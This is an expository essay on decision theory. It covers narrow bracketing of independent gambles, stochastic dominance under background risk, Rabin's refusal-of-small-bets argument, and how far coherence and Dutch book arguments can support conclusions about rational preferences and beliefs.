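Rabin and Weizsäcker's proof places very small gambles around two different sure amounts at which the agent's aversion to risk differs. The total is the same for both choices, so giving it some weight brings the rates at which the agent trades expected return for lower risk closer together without making them equal. Because the gambles can be arbitrarily small, the proposition guarantees a dominated combination, but the loss may be too small to matter.

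### Beyond expected utility

An agent who doesn't maximize expected utility can have a constant risk premium and still choose a dominated combination. Four agents all value the low gamble at $25. The first is the square-root agent. The second weights each increase in payoff by the square of her chance of getting at least that much, so she values an even chance of $100 at a quarter of $100. The third values a gamble halfway between its average and its worst payoff. The fourth has CARA preferences with r at about 0.0244.

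| Agent | $0 or $100 | $300 or $400 | Two independent $0-or-$100 gambles together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | $25 | $348.21 | $72.86 |
| Squared chances | $25 | $325 | $62.50 |
| Halfway to the worst payoff | $25 | $325 | $50 |
| CARA | $25 | $325 | $50 |

The agent who squares chances has the same risk premium for the low gamble as for the high one, so the offers that trapped the square-root agent don't work on her. But she values two low gambles at $62.50 together and only $25 each separately. Suppose she can swap each of two single low gambles for $26, and a double gamble made of two more for $62, with all the draws independent. She swaps both single gambles and keeps the double gamble, which gives her $52, $152 or $252. Keeping the single gambles and swapping the double gamble would have given her $62, $162 or $262 with the same probabilities.

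Three offers like these will lead anyone to a dominated combination if her certainty equivalent for a bundle of independent gambles differs from the sum of her certainty equivalents for the separate gambles. If she values the bundle at less than that sum, we reverse the offers, so she keeps the separate gambles and sells the bundle too cheaply. Proposition 1 covers the special case in which one part of the bundle is a sure amount.

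Now suppose that her certainty equivalents do add up. Let X and Y be her choices from two independent sets of options, and X′ and Y′ any alternatives. Since she picked the best from each set,

CE(X + Y) = CE(X) + CE(Y) ≥ CE(X′) + CE(Y′) = CE(X′ + Y′).

The two separate maxima add up to the joint maximum, so X′ + Y′ cannot have a higher certainty equivalent than X + Y. It therefore cannot stochastically dominate X + Y, because a dominating sum would have the higher certainty equivalent. The same reasoning works for any number of independent choices.

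Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, identify all the ways of valuing gambles that rise with stochastic dominance and add up for independent gambles. Each is a weighted average of CARA certainty equivalents with different values of r, where a negative r represents a taste for risk. The average, worst and best payoffs are included as limiting cases. An agent who looks only at the best and worst payoffs can overlook an improvement in between, so some of the weight has to go elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper, *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), states that these valuations, and no others, rule out dominated combinations of independent choices. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, derive the same family from assumptions about players who may treat unrelated games separately.

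An agent can avoid dominated combinations and still make terrible trades. The agent who values gambles halfway between their average and worst payoffs uses the same rates everywhere and never chooses a dominated combination of independent gambles, but she would pay $500 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1,000.

### When the gambles are connected

Whether the gambles are independent matters a great deal. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads, another pays $100 if the same coin lands tails, and each of the four agents can take $26 in place of each ticket. Each agent values each ticket at $25, so they take the sure amount both times and finish with $52. The two tickets together would have paid $100 however the coin landed, so all four agents, including the CARA agent, end up with a statewise dominated combination and a sure loss of $48.

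The rates differ, even though she gives up $24 of expected value for each ticket, because the two sales have opposite effects on the risk in her total. With both tickets she has a certain $100. After she sells the heads ticket, she has either $26 or $126, so she has given up $24 of expected value to take on a risk. When she then sells the tails ticket, she gives up another $24 to remove that risk.

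A similar set of offers leads anyone who isn't risk-neutral to a dominated combination. Suppose she values a gamble with n equally likely payoffs at less than their average. She holds n versions of it, all depending on the same draw, with the payoffs rotated so that each appears exactly once among the versions whatever the draw. Together the versions pay a fixed sum, n times the average. She will sell each version for a little more than its certainty equivalent, and so is certain to lose almost n risk premiums in total. If she instead values the gamble at more than the average, she will keep the versions and turn down sure amounts that add up to more than the versions pay.

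Rabin and Weizsäcker derive this older result from Bruno de Finetti's theorem about *Dutch books*, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. Only a risk-neutral narrow bracketer is safe from these bets, because the average payoff of combined gambles is the sum of their separate average payoffs, whether or not the gambles are connected. They regard their own theorem as more surprising because it needs just two choices and assumes only that people ignore choices with unrelated outcomes, whereas the older result assumes that people ignore connections between their bets, which are obviously relevant.

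Most people probably consider some of their affairs together and others separately. Ke and Zhang study an agent who sorts her sources of income into groups, or brackets. She adds up the income within each bracket, finds the certainty equivalent of each total, and then adds the certainty equivalents. They don't have her add utilities, because an agent with diminishing marginal utility would then prefer $1 from each of two sources to $2 from one, although the total is the same and there is no risk.

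If an agent's sources of income can be correlated in any way, she always respects stochastic dominance only if she behaves like an expected-utility maximizer with a single bracket (their Proposition 1). This agrees with the Dutch-book result, since a risk-neutral agent makes the same choices with one bracket or many. If all the sources are independent, there is one other case in which she always respects dominance, when she has several brackets and the same CARA utility function in each (their Proposition 2).

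To avoid dominated combinations, a person has to use the same utility function for each choice. Suppose a saver has CARA preferences in two accounts, but is cautious with her pension and risk-neutral with her spare cash. In her pension, she takes $26 over the low gamble. With her spare cash, she takes an independent low gamble over a sure $49. She ends up with $26 or $126, while the reverse choices would have given her $49 or $149. Neither attitude is a mistake by itself, but together they lead her to pay to avoid a risk in one account while taking on an equal risk in the other.

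Ke and Zhang's Proposition 3 concerns partial improvements. Suppose a landlady with a job and some shares considers her wages and rent together in one bracket and her dividends in another. The proposition applies after we merge any brackets that make no difference to her choices. It then guarantees that she respects dominance in choices that affect only her wages and rent, however these are correlated, but not in choices that also affect her dividends. Merging brackets extends this guarantee to more choices and preserves it for every group of sources that already had it. But the proposition cannot rank her against a landlady who considers her wages with her dividends and her rent separately, because each is guaranteed to respect dominance in some choices where the other is not.

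## When the joint result is only worse than the best available

A freelance editor accepts every job that pays at least $60 an hour and turns down the rest. Because she applies the same minimum to every offer, she never accepts badly paid work after refusing something better. This month she could have had 20 hours of work at $80 an hour, 40 hours at $50 and 60 hours at $30. The table shows what different minimum rates would have brought her:

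| Minimum rate | Hours worked | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 20 | $1,600 |
| $40 | 60 | $3,600 |
| $25 | 120 | $5,400 |

If she cares about money and free time, no row dominates another, because each shows the most she could have earned in that number of hours. Her result is still suboptimal, because her rent and food cost $2,400 and she would gladly have worked another 40 hours to pay for them. She chose the $60 minimum in a year when she had more offers and fewer bills, and she never changed it.

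The same thing can happen with any two goods that add up across choices. If an agent always treats an hour of free time as worth the same amount of money, the best option in each separate choice also gives her the best total by that measure, as it did for agents whose certainty equivalents add up. No other combination therefore dominates hers. This holds for any positive rate, even one unrelated to what she wants, so she can still do badly if her rate is wrong.

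### What an undominated option could be best for

Even when no single option dominates the one an agent chose, a critic can sometimes show that it was wrong whatever her tastes. Consider three options:

| Option | Chance of $0 | Chance of $10 | Chance of $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Risky | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Middling | 30% | 50% | 20% |

Neither of the other options dominates the middling one, since the safe option cannot pay $20 and the risky option is more likely to pay nothing. But tossing a coin to decide between the safe and risky options would give her a 25 percent chance of nothing, a 50 percent chance of $10 and a 25 percent chance of $20. This *mixture* dominates the middling option, so any expected-utility maximizer who prefers more money to less must prefer the mixture. The mixture's expected utility is the average of the safe and risky options' expected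 utilities, so she must also prefer at least one of those two options to the middling one. Which one depends on her attitude to risk, but the middling option is never best.

If no other option or mixture of options in a finite set stochastically dominates an option, that option is optimal for some increasing utility function, so we can't fault it without knowing the agent's tastes. This is a result about convex stochastic dominance. *Convex stochastic dominance with continuous distribution functions* (Fishburn, 1974) covers gambles with a continuous range of payoffs, and *Convex stochastic dominance with finite consequence sets* (Fishburn, 1974) covers those with finitely many.

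For finitely many payoffs the reason is geometrical. If the possible payoffs from lowest to highest are x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the expected utility of a gamble X is

u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] × P(X > x₁) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)] × P(X > xₙ₋₁).

Expected utility weights the chance of getting more than each payoff by the increase in utility from that payoff to the next, so choosing an increasing utility function means choosing a set of positive weights. Each option can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are these chances. The options and their mixtures form a flat-sided shape. If no point in the shape is at least as high as the chosen option in every coordinate and higher in at least one, some set of positive weights gives the chosen option the highest weighted sum. It is then the best choice under the utility function those weights define.

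In *A Portfolio Optimality Test Based on the First-Order Stochastic Dominance Criterion*, Kopa and Post (2009) applied the idea to investments. They compared the US stock market portfolio with every portfolio an investor could build from benchmark funds, which grouped shares by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value. They concluded that no investor who prefers more money to less would hold the market portfolio, because small companies and value stocks had offered such attractive returns. They assumed no particular shape for the distribution of returns, but they had to estimate it from past data. An investor who expected those high returns from small companies and value stocks to disappear could still reasonably hold the market portfolio.

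When an option passes this test, some utility function justifies choosing it, though that function may be peculiar. A critic therefore cannot show from the options alone that the agent chose wrongly, and needs independent evidence of what she wants.

### A hundred refused bets

Suppose someone offers a woman 100 independent bets. Each has an even chance of losing her $100 or winning her $200. She refuses them all. If she had accepted them all, she would have lost money only if she won 33 or fewer. Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, gives the expected gain as $5,000, the chance of any loss as 1 in 2,300 and the chance of losing more than $1,000 as 1 in 62,000. He writes that "a good lawyer could have you declared legally insane" for turning this down.

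The lawyer could not rely on dominance. Any combination that includes at least one bet might lose money, and so might any mixture that gives such a combination some chance of being played. Refusing every bet cannot lose money, so nothing dominates it. No number of accepted bets dominates any other number, because accepting more lowers her worst possible result and accepting fewer lowers her best.

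Some increasing utility function must therefore make refusing all the bets optimal. Suppose she counts gains at face value and multiplies her losses by some number. Refusing a single bet makes sense if that number is more than 2. But if she takes all 100 bets together, the chance of a loss is so small that her average loss, counting any gain as zero, is only about 15 cents. Refusing them all is best only if a lost dollar matters about 33,000 times as much as a dollar gained. Few people value money this way, though someone who has exactly enough for an operation tomorrow and can't borrow might.

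The next table shows what the bets would be worth to four agents if they considered everything together. The square-root agent has $20,000 and applies her utility function to her total wealth. The loss-averse agent multiplies losses by 2.25, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate. The CARA agent has r = 0.005.

| Agent | Certainty equivalent of one bet | Certainty equivalent of all 100 | Cost of refusing all 100 |
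|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $50.00 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Square root of wealth | $49.72 | $4,977 | $4,977 |
| Loss-averse | −$5.56 | almost $5,000 | almost $5,000 |
| CARA | −$1.65 | −$165 | nothing |

Only the loss-averse agent would make an expensive mistake by bracketing narrowly. She refuses each bet because she would pay $5.56 to avoid it, yet she would value just two of them together at $37.50. The CARA agent also refuses each bet, but she is right to, because the whole series has negative value for her. Both agents refuse the same bets and end up with the same money, so we cannot tell from their results which one made a mistake.

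### Is it wrong to refuse the bets or to accept them?

The economist Paul Samuelson made this kind of bet famous in 1963 by discussing a colleague who turned down a single bet but would have accepted a hundred. Samuelson argued that an expected-utility maximizer could not do both. Suppose the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth he might reach during the series. After 99 bets he would rather stop than take the last one, so he prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. On these assumptions, accepting the series would be the mistake.

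Rabin accepts the logic but thinks the assumptions are absurd for anyone whose utility depends on total wealth. If wealth is divided into steps of $100, someone who refuses the bet values the two steps she could win, taken together, no more than the one she could lose. If she refuses it at every level of wealth, the value of a step has to keep shrinking as she gets richer. If it shrinks at a steady rate, each step must be worth at least 1.618 times as much as the next, which multiplies to about 800 quintillion over a hundred steps. Rabin calculates that the colleague would have to value a dollar that many times more if he were $10,000 poorer. On the same assumptions, Rabin reports, the colleague would have to turn down an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000.

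Milder caution leads to similar results. Rabin proves that if an expected-utility maximizer with diminishing marginal utility turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount at all. Similar results follow even if she refuses the smaller bet only below a certain level of wealth. If she refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever she has less than $350,000, then at $340,000 she must refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

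Refusing the hundred bets is still not dominated, but the critic can now check the most obvious defence of the refusal, that the woman is very cautious about her total wealth. If she is, she should also refuse to risk $200 for an even chance of $20,000. If she would accept that bet, her refusals need a different explanation. Rabin thinks loss aversion, combined with people's tendency to judge risks in isolation, is a better one. He expects that someone might well, on each of 100 days, turn down a bet like the ones she refused, but accept all 100 if they were offered together.

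The argument does not rule out every utility function. One that drops steeply just below her current wealth and is ordinary everywhere else can justify refusing all 100 bets today without making her refuse them after a windfall. She could even accept the chance of $20,000, if the prize were large enough to outweigh the steep drop. But these would be strange preferences for most people, and a critic could ask the woman whether she has them.

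### Adding the risks she already has

The refusal was undominated because it avoided any risk of loss. In real life her wealth would probably rise or fall for other reasons, and once we include those risks, the same refusal can become dominated.

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2020), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove that if two gambles X and Y have finite average payoffs and X's is higher, there is some independent random amount Z such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. The proof uses the gap between the two distribution functions, Y's minus X's. Added up over all amounts, this gap equals the difference in average payoffs, so its total is positive even if it is negative at some amounts. Adding Z replaces the gap at each amount with a weighted average of the gaps around it. If the weights vary slowly enough, the positive gaps outweigh the negative ones at every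 amount.

For any finite list of gambles with different averages, a single noise variable Z can make every gamble with a higher average dominate every gamble with a lower one. Anyone who respects stochastic dominance would then choose as though she were risk-neutral. If Z has a finite average, it cannot make a gamble with a lower average dominate one with a higher average, because a dominating gamble always has the higher average.

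The theorem guarantees only that some suitable Z exists. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, work out how much risk is enough for a particular bet. Suppose that, without the bet, the agent's chance of having a dollars or less is proportional to exp(a/λ) for any low amount a. The larger λ is, the more slowly this chance shrinks as a falls. Someone then offers her an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11. A loss multiplies her chance of ending up with a or less by exp(10/λ), and a win multiplies it by exp(−11/λ). With λ at $200, these factors are 1.051 and 0.946, which average 0.9989, so taking the bet makes her about a tenth of a percent less likely to end up with a or less.

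The factors average exactly 1 when λ is about $110. This number is the bet's *riskiness*, R(X), which Aumann and Serrano defined in 2008 as the solution of

E[exp(−X/R)] = 1.

It is the reciprocal of the value of r at which a CARA agent is indifferent to the bet. Mu and colleagues compare it with the *exponential size* of the background risk, S(W), which is the reciprocal of the fastest proportional rate at which the density of W ever rises. They prove that W + X stochastically dominates W whenever

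R(X) ≤ S(W).

The condition cannot be relaxed. If S(W) is any smaller than some number, there are bets with that riskiness that the background risk does not make dominant. The required standard deviation depends on how her wealth is distributed:

| Bet | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with mean $100,000 and a floor of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose $10 or win $11 | $156 | $200 | $3,318 |
| Lose $100 or win $110 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
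| Lose $1,000 or win $1,100 | $15,568 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

The Laplace and logistic distributions are roughly bell-shaped, but they make extreme results more likely than a normal distribution does. For comparison, Mu and colleagues put the standard deviation of a $100,000 investment in a US index fund at about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year.

The hundred bets are easy to justify in this way. One bet to lose $100 or win $200 has a riskiness of about $208. All 100 together have the same riskiness, because the average of exp(−X/R) for independent bets is the product of their separate averages, each of which is 1 at this value of R. So if the woman's other wealth has a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of $377 or more, accepting all the bets stochastically dominates refusing them all. If it is normally distributed around $100,000 and cannot fall below zero, a standard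 deviation of about $5,000 is enough.

### How much the background risk proves

A critic who relies on these results no longer has to know the woman's attitude to risk, but has to know a good deal about her finances. Her other risks must be unavoidable and independent of the bets. There must also be no limit to how badly her other affairs could go. If there were, losing a bet on top of the worst case would take her below that limit, so dominance would fail, and an agent who cares only about the worst possible outcome would still refuse the bets. Normally distributed risk is not enough either, because its extreme losses become unlikely too fast, and a sufficiently risk-averse CARA agent would still be right to refuse.

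Nobody can measure the chance of losses so rare that they have never happened. Mu and colleagues more realistically suppose that something, such as limited liability, keeps her final wealth from falling below a floor. The shape of the distribution below the floor then makes no difference, so even normal risk can be enough. But this works only if larger losses would really leave her no worse off once she reached the floor.

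The thick tails also mean that a CARA agent cautious enough to refuse the bet by itself would have an expected utility of minus infinity with or without it, so her utility function would give her no basis for choosing. The result therefore does not contradict Rabin and Weizsäcker's finding that narrow bracketers with CARA preferences never choose a dominated combination of independent gambles, because that finding requires certainty equivalents to exist.

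The dominance is also stochastic rather than statewise, because if the woman accepts the $10 bet and loses, she is $10 poorer than if she had refused it, whatever happens to her investments. To criticize her refusal, we need the premise that only the distribution of her final wealth matters, as we did for Tversky and Kahneman's problem when the gambles were drawn independently.

When these conditions hold, the refusal is dominated, and a critic can fault it as securely as the choice of A with D. If they nearly hold, because the background risk is very large but limited, a person who refuses the small bet can defend herself only by caring intensely about extremely unlikely disasters. Weaker assumptions may also be enough for particular preferences. Under the version of prospect theory that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, a background risk with a standard deviation of only $62 is enough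 to make the agent accept the $10 bet, whether that risk is Laplace, logistic or normal.

Mu and colleagues conclude that no theory can combine reluctance to take small bets, respect for stochastic dominance and attention to a plausible amount of background risk. Since people do refuse small bets, and few theorists want to give up dominance, they infer that people must be ignoring their other risks. On their account, the woman makes a mistake even if she is offered one bet instead of a hundred, as long as she refuses it without considering the rest of her finances.

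### Finding out what the agent wants

If the critic knows too little about the woman's other risks to show that her refusal is dominated, the case against her depends on her aims, which her refusals don't reveal. The refusals indicate an enormous fear of loss and no mistake if we assume that she considered the bets together, but an ordinary dislike of losses and a mistake worth almost $5,000 if we assume that she considered each bet separately. Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that this problem affects estimates of risk aversion generally, since they can change by several orders of magnitude depending on what researchers count as a person's wealth.

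One way to get better evidence is to show her the combinations and let her choose among them. Rabin and Weizsäcker did this with their problem involving a sure $850 and a sure loss of $650. Taking both sure amounts leaves a certain $200, which is also the highest average available, so it is the best choice for anyone who dislikes risk. Of the people who saw the four combinations with their totals, 72 percent chose it, compared with only 35 percent of a second group who saw the same problem as two choices. Some of the rest of the second group chose a combination that was not dominated, but the answers to the joint version suggest that many of them would have preferred the $200.

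Different people saw the two versions, so these answers are evidence about the group. To say that a particular person missed what she wanted, we would have to give her both versions. A joint presentation is also an imperfect guide to people's aims. In another of the problems, 29 percent of people chose the dominated combination even when they could see all the totals, and Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this.

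A stated goal is easier to obtain but often too vague. A saver who says she wants to be richer "within reason" has not told us how much risk she would accept for another $1,000. A more precise goal, such as having $10,000 by June, lets us rank combinations by their chance of reaching it, but she may not mean it literally. Few people with that goal would be indifferent between missing it by a dollar and missing it by $9,000. People also leave out things they take for granted, such as a tuition bill. It helps to ask about the goal before the results are known, and to check the answer against her other choices.

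When an agent is assigned an objective, someone else decides what counts as doing well. Suppose a company tells 100 branch managers to maximize its expected profit, and each turns down an independent project with an even chance of losing $100,000 or making $200,000. Together they have given up $5 million in expected profit, so by the assigned objective every manager chose badly. But if a manager would lose his job after one failed project and gain little from a success, turning the project down may have been best for him. The assigned objective is good evidence of what the owners want, but not of what the manager wants. Its wording may also fail to capture what the owners want, since they might not want expected profit maximized if one bad year could bankrupt them.

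### Measuring the shortfall

Once we choose an objective, we can compare the agent's result with the best one available. The measures used for dominated choices don't help here. If we deduct any positive amount from another option, however small, that option doesn't dominate the hundred refusals. The money pump index is zero for someone whose purchases are consistent, even if they suit her badly.

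The difference in expected value is the simplest measure, but it assumes everyone is risk-neutral. For the CARA agent, it would give a loss of $5,000 when there was none. The difference between certainty equivalents, which we used to calculate the saver's loss of $623, avoids this error but is only as accurate as our estimate of the agent's utility function.

Reporting the shortfall on an assigned objective as a percentage of the best possible score can mislead if the score has an arbitrary starting point. An agent who scores 100 out of a possible 200 has fallen short by half, but if everyone receives 1,000 points for taking part, the same performance becomes 1,100 out of 1,200, a shortfall of about 8 percent. Measuring the share of the possible improvement over a baseline, such as the score from choosing at random, avoids this problem because the result is the same in both versions.

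Rabin and Weizsäcker warn that counting dominated choices is no substitute for any of these. They write that to find out how much utility people forgo, we would have to measure the loss using the preferences people seem to have and the choices they actually face. Someone who takes A with D whenever she meets Tversky and Kahneman's problem makes a dominated choice, but may lose little more than ten cents each time. The loss-averse woman who turns down a hundred bets, and has no other significant risks, loses almost $5,000 without making a dominated choice.

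## What a coherence argument can conclude from each kind of result

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* builds a coherence argument from a hospital budget. An administrator called Robert has $100 million and many ways to spend it. A liver transplant for a five-year-old costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three.

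Suppose Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible, and the hospital could use ten of these machines. He pays $1 million for the transplant, which saves one life, and turns down the machines, which would have saved 30 lives for the same price. His choices are dominated by dimension, because buying the machines instead would have saved 29 more people and left as much money for everything else. This loss is possible because he paid $1 million for a life in one choice and refused to pay $33,333 for a life in another. Yudkowsky concludes that if Robert saves as many lives as he can, his choices must look as though he puts a single dollar value on a life, even if he hates the idea.

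Robert doesn't have to value all lives equally. He might move $100,000 from a program that would save eight old people to one that will save two children, because he thinks a child's life is worth five old people's. Nobody can criticize that decision without disputing his values. But suppose he also makes two decisions in other departments that each give up one child to save two old people. Together, the three decisions save the same number of children and four fewer old people than if he had made none of them. No relative value of old and young lives could justify all three, as long as he wants to save old people at all.

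Inconsistent prices lead to a dominated result only if Robert can move money between the options. Yudkowsky supposes that Robert has $4 million left and cannot afford an option that saves 15 lives for $5 million, so he spends it on saving 8 lives. He has passed up lives at $333,333 each and paid $500,000 each, but no combination he could afford would have done better. Consistent choices don't determine an exact price. If Robert accepts everything below $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000 and never sees an option in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000.

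### From a loss to a rule about preferences

In general terms, the argument is:

1. If an agent's preferences break a certain rule, there is some series of choices in which acting on them gives it a dominated combination.
2. A rational agent would not be liable to such a result.
3. Therefore, a rational agent's preferences obey the rule.

Writers who use the argument to predict what AI systems will do replace "a rational agent" with "a sufficiently advanced AI system". The second premise then becomes a forecast rather than a standard of rationality, so it needs different evidence. In both versions the loss can be hypothetical. A diner with circular preferences about pizza is open to the criticism even if she never meets a waiter who exploits them.

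The argument fails if we replace "dominated" with "merely suboptimal". A result is merely suboptimal only if another ranks higher on the agent's utility function, but the argument was supposed to establish that the agent's preferences fit a utility function. A commenter on *Let's look for coherence theorems*, a post that tries to state the first premise precisely, admits to not knowing how to say, "without turning it into a tautology", that an agent who doesn't maximize expected utility won't get the maximum expected utility.

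A suboptimal result doesn't count against an agent's utility function, even if we already know what that function is. The freelance editor who kept an outdated minimum rate had consistent preferences about money and free time, but needed to change that rate. The diner has to change her preferences, because no way of acting on all three would serve them.

### When a dominated result is nobody's mistake

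The second premise is plausible only for some dominated results. Police question two prisoners separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve five years. This result is dominated, because both would have served only one year if they had stayed silent, but neither prisoner chose the combination. A critic who treats the pair as one irrational agent overlooks that they are two people with different goals.

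One person can have different ends at different times. Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, discusses Derek Parfit's example of a Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at 20 and knows he will be an equally fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. At 20 he can sign a binding contract that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give the other $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to give, whatever he does at the other age. The donations cancel out, and at both ages he would prefer making neither to making both. Hedden compares this to a prisoner's dilemma between two stages of one life. The man wastes $100,000, but that doesn't show that his preferences were inconsistent at either age.

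The better combination also has to be one that the agent could have foreseen. Suppose a man sells his bicycle for $200 in March because he is moving abroad for a job. In April the employer cancels the job, and he buys the bicycle back for $230. He ends up with the same bicycle and $30 less, as he would after a money pump. But in March he had no reason to expect the cancellation, so he couldn't have followed a plan to keep the bicycle if the job was going to fall through.

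Hedden describes a stranger problem, in which every available combination is worse than another. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to a woman one at a time, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a minute. If she eats infinitely many slices she goes to Hell, and if she eats finitely many she goes to Heaven. She wants above all to reach Heaven, and then to eat as much apple as possible. One more slice never changes a finite number into an infinite one, so at each offer she does better by eating. If she eats every slice, she goes to Hell, but if she stops after finitely many, she could have eaten one more and still reached Heaven. If a dominated result were enough to justify criticizing her, she would be open to criticism whatever she did. A dominated result can therefore justify criticism only if at least one available combination is undominated.

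A coherence argument also requires that the agent has lost something she cares about. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, imagines an airline that boasts of money-pumping a passenger who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. She ended up where she started with less money, but she wanted to see Paris.

Finally, her choices have to express her preferences. A tired shareholder who means to sell 100 shares may click "buy" by mistake and then have to sell 200, paying a second commission. Without the mistake, she would have ended up with the same number of shares and more money. But she would have corrected the click at once if she had noticed it, so the loss is evidence about her attention, not about how she values shares. If she made the same pair of trades every week and defended both, a critic would have grounds to call her preferences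 incoherent.

### Inconsistent preferences or narrow bracketing

When all these conditions hold, something is wrong with the agent's choices, but not necessarily with her preferences. The square-root agent who gave up $22 obeyed every axiom of expected utility within each choice. She only needs to apply her existing utility function to the combinations.

A critic can often tell narrow bracketing from circular preferences by showing the agent all the combinations in a single choice. The square-root agent will reject the dominated combination once she sees the totals. The diner with circular preferences will still prefer another slice to whichever one she picks, even if the waiter puts all three on the table. Someone who knowingly picks a dominated total has a third fault, since she isn't bracketing narrowly and may not have circular preferences either.

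An agent can also break the axioms without ever choosing a dominated combination of independent gambles. The agent who valued gambles halfway between their average and worst payoffs did this. A dominated result supports a rule about preferences only if narrow bracketing is ruled out as the cause, usually by assuming that the agent knows what offers are coming and considers them together.

### Fair bets that are unfair together

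The same difficulty arises in Dutch book arguments, which use a guaranteed loss to criticize an agent's degrees of belief. Suppose a woman is 60 percent confident that a coin will land heads and 70 percent confident that it will land tails. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads and 70 cents for one worth $1 on tails. If she buys both, she pays $1.30 and gets back $1 however the coin lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet in such a book is fair by the agent's own betting rates, but the bets together guarantee a loss.

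The argument needs a rule for pricing both tickets together, called the *package principle*. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) states it as follows: if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for the two. In 1986, Frederic Schick made prominent the objection that the value of a second bet to someone may depend on what she already holds, so two bets that are fair separately need not be fair together. Patrick Maher has also pressed this objection.

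The woman with the coin could use this defence. Once she has paid 60 cents for the heads ticket, adding a tails ticket would guarantee her a dollar. The tails ticket would therefore add 40 cents to the value of what she has, so she can refuse to pay 70 for it. The seller profits only if she prices the second ticket as though she didn't own the first, which is narrow bracketing.

This defence is sound for some agents. The four cautious agents who valued the $100 heads and tails tickets at $25 each would have valued the pair at $100, because the second ticket removes the risk of the first, so they have good reason to break the package principle. But suppose the woman with the coin is indifferent to risk and only wants money. Owning the heads ticket then gives her no reason to value the tails ticket differently, and she has learned nothing that makes tails less likely. If she values the tails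 ticket at 70 cents before buying the heads ticket and 40 cents afterwards, she is using two different estimates of the same chance. Defenders of Dutch book arguments can say that her estimates were inconsistent from the start, whether or not anyone sold her both tickets, and that the sure loss only makes the inconsistency easy to see.

I think the defenders' reply is good, but it changes the argument. The fault is now that she values the same thing in two different ways. A critic has to show that both valuations are of the same thing before concluding anything from the loss, and for a risk-averse agent they often aren't.

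### Elga's two bets

A dominated result can also come from refusing offers. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses such a result to attack the view that evidence sometimes calls for a range of probabilities instead of a single number. He describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. A person might reasonably put the chance that the next object is toothpaste between 10 and 80 percent, but it seems silly to say that it is exactly 54 percent.

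Call the claim she is unsure about H. Elga offers two bets on it, one immediately after the other:

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

He tells her about both bets in advance. She cares only about money, values each dollar equally, and will not change her mind about H between the offers. If she gives H a single probability p, the average gain from bet A is 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive if p is below 60 percent. The average gain from bet B is 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive if p is above 40 percent. Every p meets at least one of these conditions, so someone with a single probability who follows these averages always accepts at least one bet.

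Someone whose probability ranges from 10 to 80 percent has no such guarantee. For each bet, part of her range favors taking it and part doesn't. Many theories of imprecise probability therefore allow her to refuse bet A and then bet B. She would end up with nothing when she could have had a sure $5, so refusing both bets is statewise dominated. Elga infers that a perfectly rational agent has precise probabilities.

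Elga considers several ways to avoid this conclusion. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, here 45 percent. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45, which is no less arbitrary than a precise probability. Another is to say that refusing bet A narrows her range to between 60 and 80 percent, so that she will then accept bet B. Elga objects that this changes her opinion without new evidence. By the same rule, putting on a poncho would make someone who is unsure about the weather confident of rain.

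She might instead plan to accept bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, her choice about bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered her bet A, so she has no reason to treat it differently. He thinks that, without further explanation, a rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a rule against breaking mirrors. Defenders of *resolute choice* disagree, because they think a rational agent can be bound by her own earlier plans.

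Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that one rule escapes his argument. Under this rule, an agent chooses the option whose lowest average payoff across her range of probabilities is highest. With a range of 10 to 80 percent, bet A's lowest average is −$5 and bet B's is −$7.50, so she would refuse either bet if it were the only one. But if she looks ahead, she sees that after accepting bet A she will want bet B as well, because the two together guarantee $5. If she refuses bet A, she will also refuse bet B and get nothing. She therefore accepts both. Elga notes, however, that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

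Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue more broadly that Elga assumes too much and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable series of decisions. The rule Elga concedes is enough alone to show that imprecise beliefs don't have to cause the $5 loss. An agent who follows it loses the $5 if she considers each bet by itself and collects it if she looks ahead, with the same beliefs in both cases.

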